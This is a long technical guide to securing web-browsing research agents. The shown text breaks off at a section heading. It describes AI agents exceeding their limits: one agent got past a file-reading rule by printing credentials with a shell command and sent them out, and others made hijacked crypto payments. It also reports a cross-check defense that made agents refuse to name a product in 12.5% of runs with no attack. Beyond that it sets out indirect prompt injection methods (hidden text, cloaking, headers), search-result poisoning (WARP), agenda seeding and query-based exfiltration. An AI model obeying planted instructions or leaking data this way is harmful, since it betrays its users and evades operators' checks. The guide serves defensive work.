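# Securing research agents that browse the web, download files and call data APIs

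## What a research agent does and what it exposes

A research agent is a language model that researches a question over many steps and then writes a report with citations. During those steps it searches the web, reads pages, downloads files, runs code and calls outside services. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one called Deep Research, and academic groups have released open-source versions. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey from Peking University (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes products that visit hundreds of pages within minutes to tens of minutes.

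Users never see most of what the agent reads, and anyone who can put text where the agent will find it can influence the result. The agent also has access to things its user would not give a stranger, such as internal documents, keys to paid services and a machine that runs code. Most security problems of research agents come from this combination of outside influence and sensitive access. Untrusted content is the usual term for anything the agent takes in that someone other than its user or operator could have written or altered.

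In this invented example, a company asks a research agent to compare household electricity prices in 12 countries. In 30 minutes the agent reads 120 web pages, or one every 15 seconds, and nobody checks them. It downloads 30 files (PDFs, spreadsheets and ZIP archives) and calls two data APIs, which are services that deliver data to programs. Each API requires a secret key. The agent also has a confidential document that describes where the company plans to expand.

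### One run, step by step

The language model only produces text. When that text contains a request for a tool, a surrounding program called the harness carries out the request and appends the result. The model then continues from the longer text, which is called its context. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* lists the requests that the company's research models can make: search, open a page, find something in a page, run code and query a connected data source.

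The run begins with a search. The model writes a query and the harness sends it to a search provider, which returns titles, extracts and addresses in an order that a third party has chosen. The query can reveal more than the user intended. For example, "household tariff Portugal" reveals very little, but adding a launch date from the planning document would disclose the plan to the provider.

To fetch a page, the model picks an address and a fetcher (a simple download program or a full browser) requests it. The page's text then enters the model's context. The site's owner can log the full address, so any data the model puts in it can reach the owner.

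Official tariff tables are often stored in files. A downloader saves each file to a staging area, where it stays until something opens it. An unopened file can do little except take up space, but it may be much larger than expected or of a different type than its name suggests.

The agent then opens the downloaded file with a parser, a program or library that reads a file format and extracts its text or data. This creates two separate dangers. The extracted text goes to the model and can carry planted instructions, just as a web page can. A flaw in the parser's own code may also let a crafted file run commands on the machine. This second attack doesn't involve the language model, so training the model for safety can't prevent it.

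The prices in the 30 files are in different currencies and units, and only some include tax. So the model writes a normalisation script, which converts the material into one consistent table, and the harness runs it. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, the safety document for its product, describes the same ability to write and execute Python. The model writes the script just after reading 120 pages by strangers, and unless something prevents it, the script can open every file and network address that its account can reach.

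Each call to the two data APIs sends out parameters and a secret key, and may cost money. The responses enter the context like any other outside text. Finally, the agent gives the user a report whose links and images point to outside servers. If the program that displays the report loads images automatically, it sends requests to those servers without the user clicking anything. Any false price still in the report reaches a user who will base a decision on it.

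The system card describes the model as "pivoting as needed in reaction to information it encounters". This makes it useful for research, but it also means that a page the model reads early in a run can influence its searches much later. *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, points out that a run often lasts more than ten minutes with no human in the loop. OpenAI requires developers to turn off approvals for connected data sources in deep research, reasoning that searching and fetching only read data.

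### Why a language model mixes up data and instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could leave instructions on a web page and wait for someone else's model to retrieve them, and they demonstrated this against the GPT-4 chat in Microsoft's Bing. They compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

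Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which tell the database engine in advance which part is the command and which part is data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that no equivalent exists for language models. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so a parameterised query would have no such distinction to rely on.

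As a substitute, developers wrap each stretch of text in markers that name its role (system, user, tool output and so on) and train the model to rank the roles, so that it should use a tool's output as information but never follow instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured whether the model keeps track of the markers. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. When they applied it to a real conversation, the perceived role depended on the style of the text, and the markers made almost no difference. The classifier rated passages in which the model reasons to itself as 85% "own reasoning" with the correct markers,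 83% with no markers, and 85% with markers that labelled everything as user text.

This matters for attacks because a model relies on its own reasoning. When Ye and colleagues planted fake reasoning in a model's input, the attack worked in 61% of attempts. When they reworded the same arguments so that they no longer sounded like the model, it worked in 10%. This finding explains how a model can resist every familiar attack phrase and still fail against an unfamiliar one. The model has learned to recognize attacks by their wording rather than by where the text comes from. The six models in these tests all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

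Models also choose between conflicting instructions based partly on where they appear. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, and varied only how the instructions arrived. When both were in the same message, the models followed the earlier one in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, that share was only 23 to 63%. The researchers also put an operator's policy at the start, in the system message, which is supposed to take priority. Every Qwen model followed later instructions over the policy in most conflicts, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they acted. A research agent's input has the same layout, with the operator's rules at the top and the latest web page at the bottom.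 The study used harmless conflicts, such as which style of field name to use, and did not include the largest commercial models, so the percentages are weak evidence about attacks on those models. Perhaps more worrying, at most 2.9% of the replies that chose a side mentioned or hedged the conflict, by the researchers' keyword count, so a user would usually not notice it.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that training agents to separate data from instructions cleanly would not be enough, because that is the wrong distinction. For example, a regulator's page might carry the notice "this table contains errors, use the corrected file at the address below". A competent researcher would follow this instruction even though it appears in untrusted content, but an attacker can write the same notice. An agent will use the wrong table if it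 ignores all such notices, and will sometimes download an attacker's file if it obeys them. The paper concludes that any fixed rule either blocks some legitimate requests or lets some attacks through.

The paper supports this with 4,200 pairs of emails that differ in a single clause, where one version of each pair claims an authority that the user may never have granted. Two of Meta's injection detectors did little better or worse than random guessing at telling the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test is slightly unfair because the detectors saw only the email and could not know what the user had permitted, but that missing information is central to the argument. The impossibility argument is informal, as the paper acknowledges, and it assumes the agent cannot check a claim independently, which it can do where a second official source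 exists.

Ye and colleagues found that a plain injected command got five of their six models to give up a secret file in at most 2% of attempts. But even a low success rate matters when an agent reads many items over many runs. Suppose, for illustration, that one item in a thousand carries planted instructions and that the model follows 2% of them. The electricity run takes in 150 pages and files, so its chance of a hijack is about 150 × 0.001 × 0.02, or 0.3%. A company that makes a thousand such runs should expect about three hijacks, and possibly more if attackers rewrite the pages that failed. David C advises treating the model as "inherently confusable" and focusing on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do regardless of the model's output.

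### Three conditions that together allow data theft

A confused model can leak only the data it can access, and only if it has a way to send that data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

The electricity agent has private data, exposure to untrusted content and ways to send data out. It holds the planning document, and also the two API keys if the harness puts them anywhere the model can read. Its untrusted content is the 120 pages, the 30 files and everything the APIs return. Data can leave through search queries, web addresses, API parameters, any connection that a script opens, and the links in the finished report. People probably overlook these routes because none of them looks like an upload button. In the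 same guide that calls human review of read-only tools less valuable, OpenAI warns that a malicious data source can return no results along with a request to include all customer information in the next search. Read-only access prevents changes to the source's data but doesn't limit what the agent puts in a query.

The agent may have permission for each action in such a theft. It is allowed to read the planning document and to search the web, and the harm arises when text from the document ends up in a search. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviews 116 papers, treats it as a defining property of attacks on agents that harm comes from combining authorised actions rather than from any one of them. A permission check that looks at one action at a time will miss this harm.

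A November 2025 demonstration shows the three conditions in a real product. Willison describes how the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that posed as an integration guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected cloud credentials from the user's files and sent them to an outside site through its browser. Two safeguards failed to prevent this. A rule stopped the file-reading tools from opening the credentials file, so the model printed the file with a shell command instead. The browser could visit only sites on an allowlist, but the default list included one where anyone can log incoming requests.

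Willison's remedy is to remove one of the three conditions, and he thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. This is harder for a research agent than for most agents, because it has to search and fetch, and both send something out. A builder can narrow these channels but not close them while research is going on. The agent also can't avoid untrusted content without giving up the web. That leaves the private data. OpenAI suggests running the public research first, without the confidential source, then calling the model again with that source connected and web search switched off. In the electricity example, the agent would gather its prices before it saw the planning document. Notes from the public phase can still carry planted instructions into the private one, but the agent then has no way to send data out, provided that the finished report loads no external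 content when somebody opens it.

Working in phases prevents the agent from using the plan to decide what to look up. Where that is unacceptable, David C passes on the rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After reading an anonymous web page, for example, the model should have no more access than the page's author would get.

### What can be lost, and who could cause it

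Before choosing safeguards, a builder should list what there is to lose. David C suggests judging an injection's impact by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

The most obvious assets at risk are private documents, here the planning document and anything else on the same disk. Keys are also at risk, and a stolen key stays useful after the run has ended and gives access to more than one document. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* gives the example of an API key that a user has left in the context and that an attacker gets the model to expose through a network request. An attack can also waste money without stealing anything, if a page causes the agent to run endless further searches that somebody has to pay for. Luo and colleagues remark that this is hard to spot in a research agent, since it is supposed to dig deeper into a topic. Computing resources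 are at risk too, because whoever controls the scripts controls a machine, and can use it for their own work or to reach other systems on the company's network.

The last item is the accuracy of the report, which is easy to overlook because it can be corrupted without any data being stolen. For example, an electricity supplier would benefit from looking cheapest in a comparison that a customer takes for neutral research. It would only need to put a flattering number on a web page, and a defence that searches for hidden instructions would not detect that.

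To describe who might cause these losses, Luo and colleagues also draw five trust boundaries, places where material passes between parties that have no reason to trust each other: between the user and the agent (B1), between the agent and the search engines and pages it uses (B2), around the result slots and the observers who can see outgoing queries (B3), between what the agent has read and what it plans next (B4), and between the report and its readers (B5). None of these boundaries surrounds the parser or the scripts, presumably because the survey mostly covers the content of reports. Someone building the electricity agent should add boundaries around both.

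The survey's attacker levels range from no attacker at all to control of a service on which the agent depends:

| Level | Who | In the electricity example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nobody; an ordinary failure | The model cites a tariff document that does not exist |
| C1 | Someone who publishes their own pages | A new "price comparison" page carries planted instructions or false prices |
| C2 | Someone who edits existing pages of others | One changed figure in a forum answer that already ranks well |
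| C3 | Someone who controls slots in the search results | An advertiser or a compromised search proxy inserts an entry |
| C4 | A malicious user | Someone with an account asks the agent for material they should not have |
| C5 | An observer of queries or traffic | A network operator sees which 12 countries interest the company |
| C6 | Someone who controls a search API, a crawler, a tool server or a sub-agent | An intruder at one of the data services alters its responses |

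The levels are safer to read as a checklist than as the weakest-to-strongest ranking that Luo and colleagues present. For example, an observer (C5) changes nothing but ranks above someone who can insert search results. The amount of research on a level also doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. Of the 34 studies in the survey, 23 assume an attacker who publishes pages and three consider edits to existing pages, although according to the survey, editing a page that agents already retrieve often works better than publishing many new ones. Only one study covers running up costs, which it rates among the highest risks. None examines an attacker who controls a search or data service, so a builder who copied the literature's priorities would leave the two data APIs unexamined.

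Failures with no attacker belong on the list because the reader of the report cannot tell them apart from attacks. If a citation leads nowhere, the model may have invented it or someone may have since taken the page down, and the same check catches both.

Chu's survey gives another reason to go through the run step by step. Chu divides an agent into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Many attacks span several layers, and the claim is weaker for those, but its practical consequence seems right. For example, a detector that scans web pages for planted instructions will not detect a spreadsheet crafted to exploit the software that parses it.

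Most of the safeguards in the table below sit outside the model. A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and system functions the code running inside it can reach. Egress is the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that adds the secret key to an approved request, so the agent never holds the key.

| Step | What acts | Exposure | Kind of safeguard |
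|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Model writes the query, search tool sends it | Private details leave in the query; manipulated results enter | Public research before private data; checks on outgoing queries |
| Fetch | Fetcher or browser | Planted instructions and false prices enter; data leaves in the address | Rules on which addresses the tool may open; an isolated browser |
| Download | Downloader | Oversized, disguised or malicious files enter | A staging area with limits on size and type |
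| Parse | Parser | A crafted file exploits a flaw; planted text reaches the model | A sandbox with no network access and no keys |
| Normalise | Script that the model wrote | The script reads or sends whatever it can reach; a wrong conversion spoils the table | A sandbox with egress closed; checks on the resulting data |
| Call APIs | API client | Keys and parameters leave; false data enters; costs mount | A credential broker, fixed formats for parameters, a spending cap |
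| Report | Model writes, viewing program displays | Links and images carry data out; false claims reach the reader | Screening of links, no automatic loading, checks of figures against sources |

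## Web pages that carry planted instructions or false evidence

A planted instruction changes what a research agent does, while false evidence makes its results wrong without changing its behaviour. Builders have tools against planted instructions, and some are fairly good, but most of these tools do nothing about false evidence because the agent's job is to draw conclusions from other people's claims.

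### How an instruction gets from the page to the model

People see a web page as their browser displays it, but a fetch tool usually gives the model the page's source code or plain text extracted from that code. An attacker can therefore add text that reaches the model but is invisible to visitors, such as white letters on a white background. Text extraction discards colours and sizes, so nothing marks the text as hidden. If the text is a false notice linking to a supposedly corrected file, and the model acts on it, the model's next tool request will be for the attacker's file.

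In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed catalogue of where planted instructions are hidden. They searched web pages and server responses for almost 4,000 known injection phrases, reviewed the matches partly by hand, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. The last column of the table below is a rule of thumb, since fetch tools differ.

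| Hiding place | Instructions found | Which fetch tools pass it to the model |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers (technical lines that a server sends ahead of the page) | 7,887 | Those that return the complete server response |
| Visible or hidden elements of the page itself | 4,608 | Most, including plain-text extractors |
| Structured data, mostly written for search engines | 1,996 | Those that return source code |
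| Comments in the code | 675 | Those that return source code |
| Page metadata, such as the description used for link previews | 221 | Those that return source code |

About half of these instructions would never reach an agent whose fetch tool drops the headers. The ones in page elements are more dangerous because almost every tool passes them on. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages containing them in a browser in January 2026, only 236 of the 4,608 instructions were visible to a visitor. Another 2,703 were hidden, and most of the rest had disappeared from their pages. The most common way to hide text was to match its colour to the background, followed by covering it with another element and placing it outside the visible area. Many pages combined several methods.

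The form in which a model receives a page also affects how often it follows planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the planted instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each page in four forms. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on source code, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the page as a browser draws it, and 0.2% on the complete server response. The researchers suggest that source code and snapshots show the model where a sentence sits, for instance inside a hidden element, while plain text does not.

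The figures for source code and server responses are low partly because a model can't follow planted instructions when it produces no output. These forms are long, and 20 to 26% of the runs failed, mostly because the page didn't fit into the model's context. Snapshots had errors in only 3.5% of runs, so they look like the best choice of the four. The 3.9% for plain text is probably too low for instructions that reach the model, since text extraction had presumably already removed some of the 100 because they were in headers or comments.

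Images can also carry attacks. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) cites attacks that alter an image's pixels to make a web agent misbehave, and Luo and colleagues expect such attacks to reach research agents as those agents start to read screenshots and charts. A text search for known phrases, like the one above, will not find them.

A site can also send agents a different page from the one it sends to people, a practice known as cloaking. Spammers have long done this to search engines. It works on agents because their fetchers' requests have features that the server can recognise. Luo and colleagues point out that a careful reader who clicks on a research agent's citation sees a clean page. None of the 34 studies in their survey examined cloaking against agents. They suggest fetching each cited page again from an independent location and comparing the copies. That seems worth doing for the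 few pages on which a conclusion depends, but somebody has to check the differences, because prices and advertisements also change between visits.

### How common planted instructions are

Khodayari and colleagues estimated prevalence using only Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the October 2025 edition, 9,676 of 1.2 billion addresses, or about 1 in 124,000, carried at least one planted instruction, and these addresses belonged to 285 hosts. The count is a lower bound because the phrase list misses unfamiliar wordings and languages other than English, and the archive contains few pages that require a login and none that a site shows only to particular agents.

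The most common template among the 15,387 planted instructions found across all sources tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, apparently to spoil the data of companies that copy websites. Other site owners forbid the reuse of personal information, or ask any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word so that they can identify it as an AI. Only 13 of the instructions tried to extract data, such as a system prompt or secrets. The 1,521 attempts to manipulate reputations matter more for research agents. Of these, 542 tell the model to treat the page as the authoritative source on its topic and cite it.

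Planted instructions also tend to stay online. Of the pages with an archived copy from 12 months earlier, 66% already had planted instructions in that copy. A list of known hostile pages would therefore be somewhat useful to an agent.

Google scanned Common Crawl too, and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no estimate of how common they are overall, so the rise could start from a very small number. Many of its matches were harmless, because research papers, educational posts and security articles quote injection phrases to discuss them (Google, 2026). Google's researchers saw no particularly sophisticated attacks but expect both scale and sophistication to grow, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. Researchers at the security firm Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which Help Net Security's *Indirect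 prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports as a sign of organised tooling.

In July 2026, the security firm Zscaler documented two campaigns aimed at money. In one, attackers built a website that looked like documentation for requests-secure-v2, a nonexistent Python library. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* that the site targeted coding assistants searching for such a library, and that its code contained text not visible in a browser. The hidden text asked the agent for a small cryptocurrency payment. The other campaign promoted a site that impersonated the cryptocurrency platform DeBank, and SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* mentions manipulated search results among the attackers' methods.

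Zscaler then built its own agent with web browsing and payment tools and ran it in a sandbox with different models. Four of 26 models made the payment, according to Hyrax's *Prompt Injection Is Architectural. Your Model Can't Save You* (2026), a vendor's blog post. It is unclear whether any real agent paid. SC Media reports that the attackers' wallet had received some payments, but none for the 0.0012 ETH that the website requested. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that the attackers kept the sum to a few dollars to stay within an agent's spending limit. Research agents rarely have a wallet, but one that can buy data from a paid service faces the same risk, and a limit per payment would not protect it against many small payments.

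### What this means for one run

We assume that 1 page in 1,000 is hostile and that 5% of hostile pages compromise the agent. The electricity run reads 120 pages, so its chance of compromise is about 120 × 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.6%. That is twice the earlier estimate, which assumed a 2% success rate over 150 pages and files.

With the measured prevalence of 1 in 124,000 in place of 1 in 1,000, the same calculation gives about 0.005%, or one run in 20,000. The risk can be much higher for a targeted topic, because an agent doesn't draw its pages at random from the whole web. An attacker who wants to reach people comparing electricity prices will plant the instruction on a page that comes up in such searches. If that page appears in 60% of runs on the topic, and the success rate is still 5%, the attack would succeed in 3% of those runs, even if the rest of the web were clean.

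The 5% figure is just as uncertain. In the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, small models followed 8% of planted instructions on plain text, while the commercial models followed 0.6% across all four forms of page. Four of 26 models is 15%, but that is a share of models, not of attempts. These figures also come from instructions written for agents in general, not adapted to the model under test, so they are weak evidence of how often an attacker who can practise on the same model first would succeed.

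### False evidence that contains no instruction

A page can distort a report without addressing the model. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested how little text this takes. Their attack, WARP, exploits the overlap in research agents' search results. An agent may run dozens of differently worded searches, but on many topics these return the same few forum threads, videos and encyclopedia articles, which anyone can edit or comment on. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the user's question and can simply find a page that comes up repeatedly and add a sentence to it.

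The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and how to cancel a subscription, through three open-source research systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) and recorded which editable pages each system retrieved most often. They then repeated the runs with a program between the agent and the search engine. Whenever the page chosen for the test appeared in the results, the program added about 13 words praising an invented product or business to the end of that page's search extract, without changing anything on the live web. In one run, the program added a sentence praising a nonexistent Mexican restaurant to the extract of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, and the report recommended the restaurant and cited the thread.

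The edited text reached the agent in 57 to 76% of runs, depending on the system. Reports cited the edited page in 34 to 61% of all runs and named the invented business in 22 to 37%. The paper's abstract gives a citation rate of 38 to 51%, and the survey by Luo and colleagues repeats it. In the paper's results, however, that range is how often reports named the business when the edited text had reached the agent.

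The attack still worked when longer pages diluted the planted text. When the systems read entire Reddit threads, the attacker's text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved, but 30 to 53% of the reports exposed to it named the target. The results also varied widely by topic. An invented roadside assistance service got into most of the exposed reports by STORM and Co-STORM, but an invented cryptocurrency got into none of STORM's. For two topics on dietary supplements, hardly any editable pages recurred, so the attack had almost no pages to use.

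In a separate test on supplements, Zhang and colleagues asked Co-STORM 460 questions about poorly tested substances, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that the researchers had made up. They ran this test because moderators of supplement forums had acknowledged, after publicity about an early draft of the paper, that people were already planting such content.

All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead. The researchers could not attack commercial products without polluting the real web, so they only counted how often those products cited editable pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent, which suggests that exposure depends heavily on how a product selects its sources.

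### Changing what the agent compares

In WARP, an attack succeeds if the report mentions the target. Getting a product ranked first is harder, because other sources contradict the advertising. Luo and colleagues tested a way around this called agenda seeding, in which the attacker introduces a new criterion on which the target wins, without disputing the mainstream verdict.

The experiment used an artificial web. For each of 20 product categories, such as portable power stations, the researchers invented five products and scored them on four ordinary criteria. One product led on three criteria and was the correct answer, and the attacker wanted to promote the third-placed product. For each category, another language model wrote 18 harmless pages that reflected these scores. A second version had only six such pages, to imitate topics that few people write about. The attacker could add three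 pages and did not know what the agent would search for.

One of the attacker's three pages was an ordinary buying guide that agreed with mainstream opinion and didn't mention the target. One added passage described an invented measure, the "Transient Load Stability Index", which reviewers supposedly overlook. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explainer, discussed this index and rated the target far ahead. After reading the guide, the agent often searched for the index by name in a later round and found the laboratory report.

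Without an attack, the agent always chose the correct product. Three pages of plain advertising got the target product ranked first in 0% of runs with 18 harmless pages and 6% with six, although nearly every report cited the advertising. When a sentence telling AI assistants to choose the target was added, the rates were 5% and 1%. With agenda seeding, they were 16% and 28%. The full experiment had 3,520 runs, but each of these percentages is based on 100 runs.

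The models differed more in how they used the new criterion than in whether they mentioned it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the invented index in all its reports but ranked the target first in only 2.5 to 7.5% of them, while Qwen3.8-Flash ranked it first in up to 47.5%. It is therefore risky to assume that a model that discounts advertising will also reject an invented criterion. The experiment used a simple agent, with three rounds of search and the models' extended reasoning switched off, and its few hundred pages represent the web poorly. Luo and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the attack is feasible, not as an estimate of its success rate against real products.

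In the electricity example, a supplier could publish a "tariff resilience score" on a site that looks independent. The page would need no instructions, and all its prices could be correct.

### Checks on the evidence

Luo and colleagues tried four defences against agenda seeding. Each figure in the table combines 160 runs from two of their models on both versions of the artificial web.

| Defence | Attacker's product ranked first under attack | Correct product ranked first without attack |
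|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Discard pages in which a model finds commands to an AI | 20.0% | 100% |
| Discard searches that stray too far from the user's question | 20.0% | 100% |
| Tell the agent to cross-check sources and distrust isolated claims | 8.8% | 86.2% |
| Mark evidence found by following up a term from a single site | 15.0% | 100% |

The detector found nothing because the pages contained no commands, yet it raised the cost of each run by about 69%. Filtering the searches also failed, because a search for an obscure stability index looks much like a diligent researcher's follow-up question. A threshold strict enough to block it would also block many legitimate follow-ups.

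The instruction to cross-check was the only defence with a large effect, but the last column shows its drawback. Much of the effect came from caution, and the agent declined to name a best product in 12.5% of the runs without any attack. Some users would accept that, because an undecided report is easy to recognise, unlike a wrong one. But under attack the agent chose the correct product in only 66% of runs, compared with 73% when it had no defence, so the caution prevented correct answers as well as wrong ones.

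Marking evidence by its origin is sensible because, if only one site has mentioned a term, pages that the agent finds by searching for that term don't independently confirm that the term matters. An obvious way for an attacker to avoid the mark is to plant the term on two sites. Against that version of the attack, the defence lowered the success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%. Counting sources fails more generally when one party can write several of them. Luo and colleagues report that in HAE-GEO, an evaluation of ten search agents, fake pages that confirmed each other made the agents worse at recognising suspicious evidence.

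A blunter approach is to block editable sites altogether. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such platforms in Co-STORM, which removed the pages that WARP edits. The reports' average quality score, as judged by another model, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that this score mostly reflects how well the model writes and barely reflects the loss of first-hand experience. Blocking is probably the right choice for comparing official tariffs, where that loss seems small, but forums may be the best evidence of which supplier answers its phone. Blocking also doesn't help against an attacker who owns an ordinary website.

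It also doesn't seem possible to catch the damage afterwards by looking for odd reports. Zhang and colleagues compared each manipulated report with the clean report on the same question, and the two were more alike than clean reports on the same topic usually are. The attack changed a sentence or two, and the agent wrote those sentences itself.

### Trained models and injection detectors

Defences against planted instructions are stronger. Developers train models to ignore commands in retrieved text, and two research methods, StruQ and SecAlign, train a model to obey only instructions that arrive in a designated channel. Ye and colleagues' findings about how models perceive roles explain the limits of this training. A model can also recognise an attack and fail to resist it. In six runs of the summarising test, Khodayari and colleagues saw a model point out the planted instruction and then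 follow it, for example by switching to German. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

A detector is a separate program or model that screens text before the research model reads it. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, a detector removed every page that carried an instruction and kept every harmless page, but the test was easy because the instruction was a single undisguised sentence. Real pages are more confusing, and roughly half of the phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues reviewed were not attacks. A crude filter would therefore remove many legitimate sources for an agent that researches computer security.

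The more serious weakness is that attackers can adapt. An attacker with access to the detector, or to a similar one, can rewrite an instruction until it passes, then publish only that version. A defence that stops 99% of a fixed list of attacks may therefore stop very few from an attacker who tests against it. Luo and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others in which such adaptive attacks broke defences against prompt injection. Luo and colleagues also found almost no such tests among the 14 studies in their survey that evaluated a defence for research or search agents.

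Some detectors look for unnatural text instead of commands. They use a language model to measure how improbable each word is, on the theory that machine-optimised attacks read like gibberish. When Zhang and colleagues tried three such methods on WARP, the planted text was slightly more fluent than the forum posts around it, so a filter for unnatural text would have removed the genuine posts first.

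A detector that is cheap to run is still useful. In the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, 54 templates account for 95% of cases, and a detector can remove such repetitive material before it does harm. The rest of the system should not depend on the detector.

### Removing what the task doesn't need

Prismata, a filter from UC Berkeley, sits between the browser and the agent and removes the parts of a page that the user's task doesn't require, without trying to recognise attacks. The difficulty is deciding what to remove, because a model has to read the page to decide, and the page may contain text designed to mislead that model.

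Villa and Tan avoid this by limiting how much of the page the model receives for each decision. A browser stores a page as a tree of nested elements, such as a section that contains a list of reviews. For every button and link, the model receives only the user's task and the chain of elements from the top of the tree to that button or link, then decides whether the task requires it. A malicious review is on a different branch, so its text doesn't affect the decision.

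Prismata labels a page's content from the outermost elements inwards. The labelling model receives an element and whatever encloses it, but not what is inside. Under a heading such as "Customer reviews", it can mark everything as written by users without processing the reviews. Nothing inside an element can receive more trust than the element itself. Ordinary code then deletes content the task doesn't need, makes the remaining user-written content read-only, and rejects clicks on elements labelled off limits.

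In tests with three types of attack on simulated websites, the filter reduced the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, from 85.5% to 0.7%. Under attack, the agent completed 23.0% of its tasks, up from 4.5% without the filter. When there was no attack, the filter lowered task completion from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. The agent was not very capable even without the filter, and the loss for a better one could be larger or smaller.

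The method depends on clues such as headings and element names. Villa and Tan checked more than 1,500 popular sites and found that about 0.1% of the sampled user and third-party content could still influence a decision about a button or link. That share is small, but an attacker would look for those places.

A larger problem for research agents is that Prismata assumes the site itself is honest and that only its visitors, sellers and advertisers might not be. In the Common Crawl data of Khodayari and colleagues, 81% of planted instructions came from the site's own operator. Many of those are in headers and comments that a filter of this type would not pass on, but if an operator writes an instruction into the main text of the page, the filter has no basis for removing it. When the task is to read reviews, the filter keeps them, so an instruction inside one still reaches the model. The model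 then cannot press the wrong button, but it can repeat a false claim or put private text into its next search. Villa and Tan say that Prismata is not meant to stop fake reviews or attacks through images.

### Plans that the agent makes before it reads

Two other designs, CaMeL and FIDES, aim for a firmer guarantee. Luo and colleagues group them among the methods that set the sequence of actions before the agent reads any untrusted content. In the electricity example, the plan might be to open the regulator's page for each of the 12 countries, extract one price, convert it to euros and put it in the table. Text from a page can only fill the slot for a price. It can't add a thirteenth page or an email to the plan, because ordinary code executes the steps and nothing the agent reads can change them. Rewording the attack doesn't get around this, which is a clear advantage over any detector.

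The guarantee holds only as long as the agent keeps to its plan. If a regulator's page carries a genuine notice that the tariffs have moved to another address, the agent has to leave that country blank, because following the notice would let a page choose its next action. Much of research consists of responding to such discoveries, such as a source that mentions a better one or a definition that differs between countries. Luo and colleagues conclude that these designs can protect actions outside the research, such as sending the finished report or writing to a database, but not the direction of the research.

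Villa and Tan raise a further difficulty for agents that operate a browser. A plan can permit or forbid a "send email" tool because the tool always does the same thing, but a click can buy a product, post a comment or open an advertisement, depending on the page. A planner that hasn't seen the page can't predict which.

A builder can still set part of the plan in advance. Steps with consequences outside the run can be limited to a list that web pages can't extend, while the agent searches and reads without restriction. When a step needs only a number, the harness can accept a number and a unit from the model that read the page and discard everything else. This keeps planted sentences out of later steps, but the number may still be false.

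The same reasoning suggests a possible defense against agenda seeding, though it isn't one of the four that Luo and colleagues tested. The user can fix the criteria before the first search and leave the plan open. For example, the user can specify that the electricity comparison will use the price per kilowatt-hour, including tax, at a stated annual consumption. The agent can then list any other measure it finds, such as an invented score, separately and leave it out of the ranking. A false price would still affect the ranking, but this can be addressed by checking the figure against a source that the beneficiary doesn't control, such as the regulator's table.

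## Private data that leaves through searches and web addresses

To read anything on the web, a research agent must send a search query or request an address, and the receiving server can log either one. Suppose the electricity agent requests an address on a stranger's site that ends in "lisbon-march". The stranger now knows the launch city and month from the planning document, even if the page doesn't exist and the agent gets only an error message.

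OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that such a request can happen in the background, as when a program loads an image or previews a link, so the user may not notice it.

### ShadowLeak

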